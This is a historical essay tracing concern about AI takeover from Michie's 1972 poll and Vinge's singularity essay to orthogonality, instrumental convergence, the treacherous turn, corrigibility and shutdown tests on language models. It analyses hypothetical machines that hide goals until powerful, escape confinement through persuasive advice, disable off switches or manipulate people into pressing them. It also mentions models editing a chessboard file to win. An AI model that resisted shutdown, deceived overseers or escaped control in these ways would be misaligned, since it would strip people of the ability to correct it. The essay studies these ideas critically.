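On the first and last days at Serbelloni, Michie used the same questionnaire to ask each participant how soon machines would approach adult human intelligence, whether they would enhance human culture or cause it to atrophy, and how great the risk of an ultimate "take-over" was. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence also answered a poll in 1972, and Michie published some of the results in *Nature* the next year.

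Of those who answered the question about takeover, about half considered the risk "negligible", most of the rest considered it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, respondents were split roughly evenly between expecting human-level machines in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50 years.

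Michie gives no numbers for the takeover question, and his wording implies that some people skipped it. About half of those who answered saw more than a negligible risk, which would be about 30 people if 60 answered but only about 10 if 20 did. He does not say how the 67 were chosen, so people interested in such questions may have been overrepresented. AI Impacts considers it unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, though Powell writes that Michie distributed the Serbelloni questionnaire to the 67.

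The answers are also hard to interpret, because "substantial" could mean 5 per cent to one person and 50 per cent to another, and "takeover" could mean a revolt or a gradual transfer of decisions. Since most respondents expected culture to benefit, some may have thought a takeover was a real possibility but would not be very bad, as Butler did in 1863.

The poll is still strong evidence that in 1972 many specialists, when asked, did not dismiss the possibility that machines would take control of human affairs. But we cannot tell from their answers whether they worried about the risk or thought anyone should work on it.

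### Weizenbaum's objection

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it even though they knew it was a program, and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as judging a defendant or treating a patient, however well computers might perform them. He thought these tasks require someone who shares the experience of being human.

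Weizenbaum also feared that people would stop taking responsibility for decisions. Many programmers work on a large program over many years, until nobody understands it as a whole. If officials keep following the program's results anyway, nobody is really making the decision. The group at Serbelloni had listed the same danger, and Weizenbaum's earlier article was part of the group's reading.

But Weizenbaum did not share the modern concern about takeover. Someone with that concern might be satisfied with a superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted, whereas Weizenbaum would still have objected to letting it judge or console anyone. His objection also does not depend on machines becoming more intelligent than people. It is closer to Gregory's argument about the machine judge, so he was less isolated among researchers than later accounts of a lone heretic suggest.

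Weizenbaum called the leaders of the field "the artificial intelligentsia". In 1976, Benjamin Kuipers and McCarthy wrote critical reviews of his book in a newsletter for AI researchers. McCarthy called it moralistic and incoherent. Michie wrote that a scientist who believed reason and knowledge were on balance forces for good would react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy".

McCarthy and Michie were right to complain about the tone of Weizenbaum's book, and he offered no clear test for which tasks to forbid. If a program cured patients whom no human therapist had time to see, he would need to explain why they should go untreated. But Michie's faith in knowledge does not resolve the worry about responsibility, which he had helped put on the list at Serbelloni.

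### Why no research field followed

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had named loss of control, an arms race and machines manipulating their designers as possible dangers, but nobody had founded an institute or a regular series of meetings to study them. Powell argues that this was because the Serbelloni group chose to postpone the subject. She calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous" and attributes it partly to threats to funding and partly to the researchers' political assumptions about the future.

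The mathematician James Lighthill assessed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in a report submitted in 1972 and published in *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973). He wanted to move money from building robots to industrial and biomedical applications, and he was especially critical of Michie's research. Michie knew before the conference that the report would probably cost him money, and Powell suggests that this is why the agenda grew to include benefits. In June 1973 Michie, Gregory and McCarthy debated Lighthill on BBC television and had to defend the value of the research itself.

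The timing fits Powell's explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial, and she says only that the report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities. Funding also explains the others' behaviour less well than Michie's, because Lighthill could not cut the budgets of Stanford, Xerox, IBM or Mitsubishi. American researchers did have funding worries of their own, and McCarthy wrote a memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), with support from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in mind. A bigger problem for Powell's explanation is that Michie, who had the most to lose, kept trying to hold further meetings for years after the report, while his better-protected colleagues lost interest.

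McCarthy's reasons for waiting also seem sincere. He had given them to Michie privately before the conference, and they followed from his belief that nobody had yet made the fundamental discoveries. The machines of the time were weak, which supported his case. In 1973 Michie reported that Edinburgh's robots could pack simple objects and stack rings on pegs. A robot at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws. Michie thought programming a machine to walk to the tobacconist's and back was much harder than getting a spacecraft to the Moon. Nobody could test a method of controlling a superintelligence on such machines, and a funding body would have had trouble telling good work from bad.

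But some useful work was possible even with weak machines. Wiener and Good had analysed problems of control without a capable machine, and researchers could have started on auditing programs with the computers of 1972. McCarthy's patience is harder to defend given his own estimate that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away. Waiting was harmless if it was five hundred years away but reckless if it was five, and he admitted that he could not tell which was true.

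The debates about AI also left little room for the subject. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 that AI was stagnating and would soon reach its limits. Papert (1968), at MIT, denied that it was stagnating in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He sympathised with people who felt that computers threatened their values, and wrote that "the steady encroachment of the computer must be faced", but he spent most of his reply on Dreyfus's technical mistakes. Critics mostly said that intelligent machines were impossible or degrading, and researchers answered that they were possible and useful. People who thought such machines were possible and dangerous, as Good did, had few natural allies on either side.

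When researchers discussed AI's effects on society, they mostly considered nearer-term ones. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) reports that the field's main international conference that year gave three sessions to funding, applications and impact. At the same conference, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues presented a survey of experts in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973). It covered possible AI products, when they might arrive and whether people should want them. The researchers started from the view that machines were "still remote" from human-level intelligence.

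## From Minsky and Vinge to the Singularity Institute, 1983 to 2013

Marvin Minsky, one of the optimists Burck quoted in 1964, warned about intelligent machines some twenty years later in his afterword to *True Names*, a science-fiction novel by Vernor Vinge. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University. The rationalists later took a good deal from him and, as far as the evidence goes, much less from Minsky, although Minsky's warning is closer to what they came to believe.

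Minsky (1984), in his afterword to *True Names*, predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step and instead express their wishes in words, gestures or examples, which huge "intention-understanding programs" would turn into code. Nobody would need to know how the code worked. Minsky thought this would be convenient but risky.

One risk is that people who let a servant choose the means may find out too late that it has misunderstood the goal. More can go wrong when the servant has a wider choice of methods. Minsky's examples were Faust, "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw". Wiener had also used the last two, but Minsky did not mention him.

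Another risk is self-deception. Minsky argued that nobody has a single inner self with clear, unmixed wishes, so people may have nothing definite to express, even though they like to think they know what they want and just have trouble saying it. Wiener had mostly treated the difficulty as one of communication between people and machines, but better communication would not be enough if Minsky is right.

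Minsky wrote that "the ultimate risk" comes from programs that make themselves increasingly powerful. He expected people to build them partly to avoid the work of deciding what they want. He suggested that a person offered three wishes by a genie might first ask what to wish for. He warned that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead such powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of people's. He cited Williamson's humanoids, Colossus and HAL as fictional examples.

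In a few paragraphs, Minsky combined Good's idea of self-improving machines with Wiener's concern that a machine's goals could have unintended results. He did not predict extinction or ask anyone to study the problem.

Minsky considerably revised the text that is now online. Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* quotes the original 1983 wording, which already includes the self-improving programs, the genie and the careless accident.

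Muehlhauser also passes on a recollection by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines from individual molecules. Drexler recalls that in about 1990 Minsky, who had chaired his doctoral committee, remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the resources of the universe into computers as a subgoal. This is the argument for instrumental convergence. It was already well known when Drexler published the recollection in 2015, so he may have remembered the remark as clearer than it was.

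Moravec gave a different reason for concern in *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he writes that machines merely as clever as people would have "enormous advantages" in competition with them. He expected the machines to win even if no one had given them a wrong goal, and he still wanted people to build them.

### Vinge and the singularity

Vinge's "first in-print fling" at the singularity was an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In a passage quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought this limit on prediction already troubled science-fiction writers, because they could no longer extrapolate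 to an interstellar future.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that von Neumann, before Vinge, had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Vinge credited von Neumann but thought he had meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Burden and colleagues observe that the term did not catch on until Vinge gave a fuller account in 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA.

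Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, large networks and their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the human brain. Greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can, because they try out possibilities in their heads, and Vinge expected the step to superhuman intelligence to be as large.

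Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed. If so, the best computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak, and hardware might stop improving before it caught up. In that case, Vinge thought, people would enjoy a golden age with no singularity.

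Drexler had proposed containing superhuman machines, either by locking them in or by building rules into them, so that people could examine and safely use their results. Vinge argued that neither method would work.

Vinge argued against physical confinement by asking his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Even with little communication, the prisoner could surely use some years of thinking to devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Ten years of the prisoner's thought would take a little over five minutes outside. The example assumes only that the prisoner thinks quickly, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, and he found it hard to describe, though he thought the difference would be profound.

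Speed alone would help the prisoner less than Vinge supposed. The masters control what information enters the house, and a prisoner can spend ten thousand years on the same few facts without learning much more about the masters. Vinge himself doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of "doggy living", would arrive at any human insight. The prisoner also needs the masters to act on the advice, and escape is much harder if they use only what they can check.

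But they would then give up much of the benefit they built the machine for, and a less careful rival might not. Vinge made this point about built-in rules like Asimov's. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He thought laws would fail for the same reason. Even if every government understood and feared the threat, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage. His case against confinement therefore depends heavily on his view of competition, which he asserted more than he argued. The only ban he discussed was a fictional one, from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

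Vinge listed human extinction as one possible result, and thought it might not be the worst. People, or minds roughly equal to theirs, might instead survive as specialised components of larger minds. He had no plan for preventing either outcome, but hoped people could influence the conditions under which the singularity began. He suggested more research on amplifying human intelligence, though he admitted he could not say this was safer.

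Vinge accepted nearly all the claims that make up the modern concern, but not the one about a misspecified objective. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits". He thought the machine would be independent because it was intelligent, as Wiener had argued in his remarks about the clever slave, whereas Minsky thought a careless design mistake was enough to create the danger.

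Vinge quoted Good's 1965 paper at length and complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". The complaint was true of that paper but not of Good's other writings. Vinge's prisoner escapes by giving advice, and Good's 1970 machine protects itself in much the same way. Vinge apparently did not know that Good had made the point first.

### The Extropians and a wider public

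The Extropians gave people a place to discuss such questions regularly, which Michie had tried and failed to arrange in the 1970s. Outsiders cannot establish who first proposed an idea there, because the posts from the first five years are closed. Muehlhauser wrote in his timeline that posts from before 1998 were private by agreement among the subscribers. When a reader pointed out that his archive also contained posts from 1996 and 1997, he conceded that he had probably got the year wrong.

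In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay. Yudkowsky was one of the thirteen who did, and the debate continued on the Extropians' list. Nick Bostrom, another of the thirteen, wrote that a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe's matter into park benches. He thought that such unintended values would require a serious mistake, and found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build such a machine. So members of this circle were discussing misspecified objectives two years before the Singularity Institute existed, though Bostrom did not yet treat them as the likely outcome.

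The subject also reached people who had never heard of the Extropians. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ended their 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, proposed in the *Wired* magazine article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that the world restrict AI and other dangerous technologies. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) replied that well-designed AI could bring equally enormous benefits and that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce.

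### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky came to the subject through Vinge and was at first an enthusiast. Yudkowsky (1998) recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post to the Extropians on 7 September, that he had borrowed a collection of Vinge's stories from a library. On page 47 he read that the world would "pass beyond our understanding". He thought "Yes, he's right," and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

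He had been sure that superintelligent beings, which he called Powers, would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one. By 1998 he still expected them to be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out their "taking us apart for spare atoms", since simple efficiency might require it. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died while giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his commitment to the singularity would hardly change if the probability of such outcomes were anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent.

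Two years before he founded the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky accepted that AI might kill everyone, but he did not think this was a reason to delay building it.

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced to the Extropians a plan for bringing about the singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) called for a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself. He wanted it by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he considered nanotechnology the invention most likely to wipe out humanity and believed that a superintelligence could prevent this if it came first. He expected some of the public to object. He wanted the project to oppose or evade any government attempt to regulate AI, if necessary by moving to Australia or China.

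The plan also called for a non-profit organisation. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. The institute, now called MIRI, says its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". On 3 September 2000, Natasha Vita-More, another subscriber to the list, asked Yudkowsky whether the institute would do research on the coming singularity or "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky (2000) answered in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

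The institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 complicate this a little, because they gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and by "Friendly" Yudkowsky meant benevolent towards people. But American charities file these forms after the year they cover, so the wording does not show what the founders intended in July 2000. Yudkowsky was certainly working on making AI safe by 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long proposal for designing such a system.

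In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that he had not yet taken the danger seriously in 2001. He considered Friendly AI a precaution, something to do "just to be sure", and was not convinced that a superintelligence could pursue a worthless goal such as making paperclips. He changed his mind while working on a science-fiction story about a physical process that forces the future towards a particular outcome without thinking. He concluded that intelligence, too, could steer the world towards any outcome. Looking back at the AI he had designed in 1997, he realised that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

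Yudkowsky dates this realisation to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Until then, he writes, he had not emotionally believed he could fail, even after he began writing about Friendly AI. He now decided that he had to stop and admit he did not know how to build a safe machine.

The date is approximate. Yudkowsky was writing about six years afterwards, in a series of posts meant to teach readers how to abandon a mistake, and a story of sudden awakening suits that purpose. He warned that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. One reader remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier, around the time of *Creating Friendly AI*. Texts from the period suggest that the change was gradual. In 1998 he accepted that AI might cause extinction, in 2001 he published a method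 for avoiding harm, and by about the end of 2002 he regarded the lack of a reliable method as a reason not to proceed.

The institute took longer to change its aim, or at least to say that it had. It replaced its stated purpose in 2007, but Burden and colleagues find it unclear exactly when it turned from building advanced AI to studying AI safety. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues still wanted someone to build Friendly AI. MIRI now says that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop all AI development until researchers have solved the alignment problem.

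This history weakens the claim that Yudkowsky started a movement by inventing a threat. He started the Singularity Institute to build the kind of AI he later feared, and he had to give up that plan when he changed his mind. The institute existed by July 2000, but preventing harm from AI did not become its main purpose until later, so that date is too early for the first organisation devoted to the concern.

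### Inheritance and independent discovery

Citations are good evidence of what Yudkowsky and his colleagues took from Vinge. Yudkowsky's 1998 post is especially useful because he wrote it before the institute existed, when he had no need to make the idea look respectable by tracing it to earlier writers. In 2010 he and his colleagues opened their paper with Good's intelligence explosion, then cited Vinge, who had himself quoted Good, for the word "singularity". The idea that machines could rapidly improve themselves beyond human control therefore reached the rationalists through at least one writer who had read Good.

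Vinge may have come to the idea on his own and found Good's paper afterwards. He told Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, that people who think about technical progress run into the singularity "for the most part independently". Vinge's stories at first made Yudkowsky want to bring the singularity closer, not fear it.

There is no comparable trail of sources for the concern about misspecified objectives. None of Vinge's thirty listed sources, many of them science fiction, is by Butler, Turing or Wiener, and the institute's 2010 paper cites none of the three. Yudkowsky attributes his change of mind to thinking about AI design and to the story he was writing.

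Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline is better evidence than an ordinary list of references, because he was looking for forerunners. He ran the institute at the time and had research assistants. They found Butler's 1863 letter, Turing's 1951 talk, Good's papers and even a little-known 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz. They missed, or left out, Wiener's 1960 article, although it appeared in *Science* and came closer than any of those to the institute's own argument about goals. Muehlhauser credited the idea to Williamson's story and listed Minsky's afterword only as a related work.

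The following year a contributor to LessWrong posted extracts from Wiener's article and reported a "strong overlap" with the site's discussions of AI risk. The contributor compared them with *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", and a debate about whether people would build AI that acts by itself or AI that serves only as a tool. The contributor would probably not have written this post if the community had already regarded Wiener's article as its foundation. One post doesn't show what everyone had read, but together with the timeline it makes it unlikely that leading rationalists knowingly took the argument from Wiener.

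They could still have absorbed some of it without knowing where it came from. Minsky had worked for decades at Wiener's university and used two of Wiener's favourite tales without naming him. He later taught Drexler, whose work Vinge and the Extropians read. The ban in *Dune* follows a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad, a name that may allude to Samuel Butler, so Vinge may have been citing Butler indirectly. One clear influence on Vinge's essay nearly left no trace. He recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as treating one's inferiors as one would want one's superiors to treat oneself. He was certain he had heard of it in the 1960s, but he could not find where Good had written it and asked readers for help.

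The evidence therefore supports the view that the idea of an intelligence explosion was inherited from earlier writers and, less strongly, that the problem of misspecified objectives was discovered independently. It cannot rule out that the second idea was passed on through a forgotten conversation, a book read in childhood or a message in the closed part of the Extropians' archive. Wiener explained the danger with a story about a wish that comes true in a terrible way, Minsky used a story about a genie, and Yudkowsky called his essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". All three could have learned from such stories, without reading one another, that getting exactly what one asks for can be a disaster.

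## What the later writers added, 2001 to 2019

By about the end of 2002, Yudkowsky had concluded that an intelligent machine could steer the world towards any outcome, even a worthless one. Between 2001 and 2019 he and several other writers worked out six arguments that Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good had at most touched on. Some of the later writers belonged to the rationalist movement, and others only had contact with it.

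### Intelligence without good aims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) put Yudkowsky's conclusion into its standard form, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting grains of sand. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory for a complicated goal, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which may not remain intelligent for long.

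Bostrom names David Hume as a forerunner of the idea that an agent's goals are independent of its intelligence, because Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Wiener and Good had taken this independence for granted in writing about machines. Good would have had no reason to insist on giving machines the aim of serving people if intelligent machines acquired benevolent aims by themselves. But neither man defended the assumption, and it needed defending, since the young Yudkowsky was confident that superintelligent beings would be ethical.

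A critic can object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and be motivated to do it. Bostrom answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly, and so could a machine that lacked whatever faculty makes moral truths motivating. Bostrom's answer works partly because he defines intelligence narrowly, but the definition suits his purpose because a machine's skill at planning is what would make it dangerous.

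The thesis is only that such a machine is possible. Bostrom also thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That guess looks weaker now that developers train language models on human writing and judgements, which gives the models a different starting point from a random goal.

Bostrom was close to the rationalist movement but did not come out of it. He was already debating superintelligence with the Extropians in 1998, and he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His article quotes Yudkowsky at length and thanks Muehlhauser for comments.

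### Values too complicated to write down

Yudkowsky's own argument is about the goal that people would want a machine to have. He holds that human values are complex, because no short rule captures them, and fragile, because a rule that leaves out even one may lead to a future with almost nothing of value. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) he imagines a device that resets time until a chosen event happens. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the device to get her far away from the building, and an explosion throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive, but he would also want her uninjured, and would not want a stranger to die in her place.

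Williamson showed in 1947 how a short, well-intended rule could go wrong. Wiener treated a bad wish as an incomplete message, which suggests that a careful person could complete it. Yudkowsky added the general claim that the conditions missing from such a wish include nearly everything people care about, so nobody could list them all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a way to avoid listing human values. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he proposed a machine that would keep refining its idea of friendliness from experience. He later proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a machine would do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", wherever those wishes agreed. Burden and colleagues describe it as more a design philosophy than a blueprint, and ask how much agreement would be enough.

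The strongest evidence against the argument is that machines can learn complicated things from examples. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, imagines someone who finds an unattended albino snake and, despite never having faced this situation, knows not to steal it because they have learned what theft is. Thorstad argues that leading AI models generalise in much the same way, and nobody had to write out a definition of theft for them. This answers the claim that people must specify their values by hand, but it does not show that a machine that knows what people value will act accordingly, and goal independence is a reason to think it might not.

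### The same subgoals for almost any goal

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, explained why a machine with a harmless goal might still fight its makers. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, lists tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". They include self-improvement, self-protection and acquiring resources.

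In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro gives the example of a robot that plays chess. It can't play if someone unplugs it, so staying plugged in serves its goal. Getting more computers does too, whoever owns them. Omohundro expected the robot to behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Such a machine would also protect its goal. If a machine loves books and an arsonist proposes to make it love burning them, it has reason to refuse, because its later self would destroy what it now values.

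Bostrom named this argument instrumental convergence. In his version, some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and he pointed out that most people file tax returns without any urge to do so. He also thought that a program that can copy itself might have little reason to preserve any one copy, so long as something with the same goal carried on.

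In 1970 Good had described a machine that arranged its own staff so that nobody could switch it off, but he had not explained why it would do this. Minsky apparently gave the reason in conversation around 1990, and Omohundro was the first to set it out as a general argument in print. Omohundro was not a member of the rationalist movement, but he had help from within it. He thanked Carl Shulman, later a co-author of Yudkowsky's, and credited him with an exception to the rule about protecting goals. In this exception, a machine might give itself a desire for revenge, and let others know, to deter attackers.

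An article in Scientific American combines this argument with Wiener's. It quotes his sentence about the purpose put into the machine, then describes a hypothetical robot whose only order is to fetch coffee. The robot has reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee if somebody turns it off.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it stops people from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Wiener's bottle factory overproduces but does not resist interference.

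Asking for fewer paperclips may not help. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32, and which can never be quite certain that it counted them correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 99 per cent sure and that each recount halves the remaining doubt. Its confidence rises to 99.5 per cent, then 99.75, then 99.875, and never reaches 100. If it places no value on what counting uses up, it will keep counting and keep gathering resources to count with. But if it values what each recount uses up as much as a tenth of a percentage point of confidence, it stops after the third, since a fourth would add only about 0.06. The example therefore depends on the machine placing no value on anything it uses up.

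In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls audience members standing up red in the face to object. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes a calmer objection, that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the moves it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs but less true of an agent with access to a computer, such as the language models that edited the file storing the chessboard when Palisade Research told them to win.

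Thorstad's objection is harder to answer. Self-preservation may help a machine achieve one goal, but the machine may have others, including respect for what people want. He adds that people worried about extinction need the stronger conclusion that machines would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would ruin many goals too. The objection does not apply to the paperclip machine, which has only one goal, but Bostrom does not show that real machines will be like that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, accepted that the earlier arguments were "primarily philosophical" and tried to supply a mathematical model.

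### A machine that behaves well while it is weak

A machine that has reason to protect its goal also has reason to hide it while people can still change it. Bostrom named the result the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a machine whose goal differs from the one its programmers meant to give it. The machine may pursue the intended goal only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, then switch to its own.

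In 2012 Bostrom had described a similar machine, whose goal is to produce digits of pi. It cooperates with people for as long as cooperation produces more digits. When destroying humanity would produce more, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". It does not need to pretend, because cooperation serves its goal at first, whereas the machine in the later version deceives people about its goal.

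The argument undermines testing. Suppose people think there is a one in ten chance that a machine is only pretending to be good. If a good machine and a pretending one would both be certain to pass a test, the chance is still one in ten after the machine passes.

The closest earlier example that *AI Risk & Opportunity* records is *The Adolescence of P-1*, Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel about a program that fakes its own death. Muehlhauser counts this as a treacherous turn, but the program does not pretend to behave well. People leave it alone because they think it is gone. The machine in Good's 1970 article is closer to a treacherous turn, since it gives its owners sensible advice until it no longer needs them. Neither example includes an argument about testing, which was Bostrom's contribution.

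Critics can reply that machines are likely to deceive badly before they deceive well, so people would probably catch clumsy attempts first and be less surprised by the turn. These early warnings would not help if people responded to each failure by training the machine until the failures stopped appearing, because they might be training it to deceive better.

### Machines that accept correction

Soares and colleagues asked whether anyone could design a machine with no reason to resist being changed or turned off. They call such a machine corrigible. It tolerates or helps with such attempts, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and makes sure people can still correct it after it modifies itself or builds other machines.

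This work came from the centre of the rationalist movement. According to *New paper* (2014), published by MIRI, Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares made up MIRI's Friendly AI research team, and the fourth author, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Bostrom's institute. Turing had thought of turning off the power and Wiener had wanted a handle for taking over a self-driving car, both considering what people would need in order to intervene. Soares and colleagues also considered what the machine would gain or lose if people intervened.

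A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose that a finished task is worth 10 to the machine, that there is a 0.3 chance of people switching it off first, and that being switched off is worth *u*. The machine "prefers" whichever action has the highest expected value. It can do one of three things:

- If it leaves the button alone, it gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × *u*, or 7 + 0.3*u*.
- If it disables the button, it finishes the task and gets 10.
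- If it gets someone to press the button, it gets *u*.

Leaving the button alone is worth 7 + 0.3*u*. Disabling it is worth 10, which is more whenever *u* is below 10. If *u* is 0, for example, leaving the button alone is worth only 7. Getting the button pressed is worth *u*, which is more than leaving it alone whenever *u* is above 10. If *u* is 20, a press is worth 20 and leaving the button alone is worth 13. The machine therefore has a reason to interfere unless *u* is exactly 10.

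The machine usually loses something by interfering, so the designers don't have to set *u* exactly. If it loses 1 by disabling the button or getting it pressed, it leaves the button alone for any *u* between about 6.7 and 11.4. If it loses only 0.1, the range shrinks to between about 9.7 and 10.1. A more capable machine would probably lose less by interfering, so its designers would have to set *u* more precisely.

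One remedy is for designers to adjust the value the machine gets from shutting down so that it always equals the machine's expected value if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that such a machine will shut down when told to and will give up nothing to change the chance of a press, but they also show how the remedy goes wrong.

In their example, the machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the value of not being shut down is 10. The compensation for shutdown rises to match, so the machine now expects 10 either way. It therefore has a reason to arrange its own shutdown after every piece of bad news, and might do something destructive to make people press the button.

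The machine also has no reason to make anything else stop when the button is pressed. If it writes software for heavy construction machinery, it will not go to even the slightest trouble to make that machinery stop on command. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem remained "wide open".

Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends a different design, which deliberately makes the machine value shutdown highly. If such a machine learns to escape human control, it will switch itself off, so its shutdown works as an alarm. A machine that cannot press its own shutdown button has reason to manipulate people into pressing it, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

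Stuart Russell and colleagues, working outside the rationalist movement, developed another approach, which is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. A request to stop then gives it information about that. In the example above, if the request lowers the machine's estimate of the finished task's value from 10 to 2, a shutdown worth 5 becomes better than carrying on. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that this reasoning fails if programmers make mistakes in the machine's model of what people value, because a request may then no longer change its estimate. Soares and colleagues had given a crude example of a machine that is sure its task is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and unsure only how. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

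Thorstad describes simple agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between a shorter and a longer life. The agents collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button extends the game from two moves to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. The new agents press it about half the time, and would do so even if the longer game offered a hundred coins. This removes one reason to resist shutdown, but it also makes them worse at collecting coins.

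### Shutdown tests on language models

Researchers now test whether AI models resist shutdown. The most comprehensive study, as of Thorstad's review, was published in 2026 by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They gave 13 models maths problems, which each model requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems.

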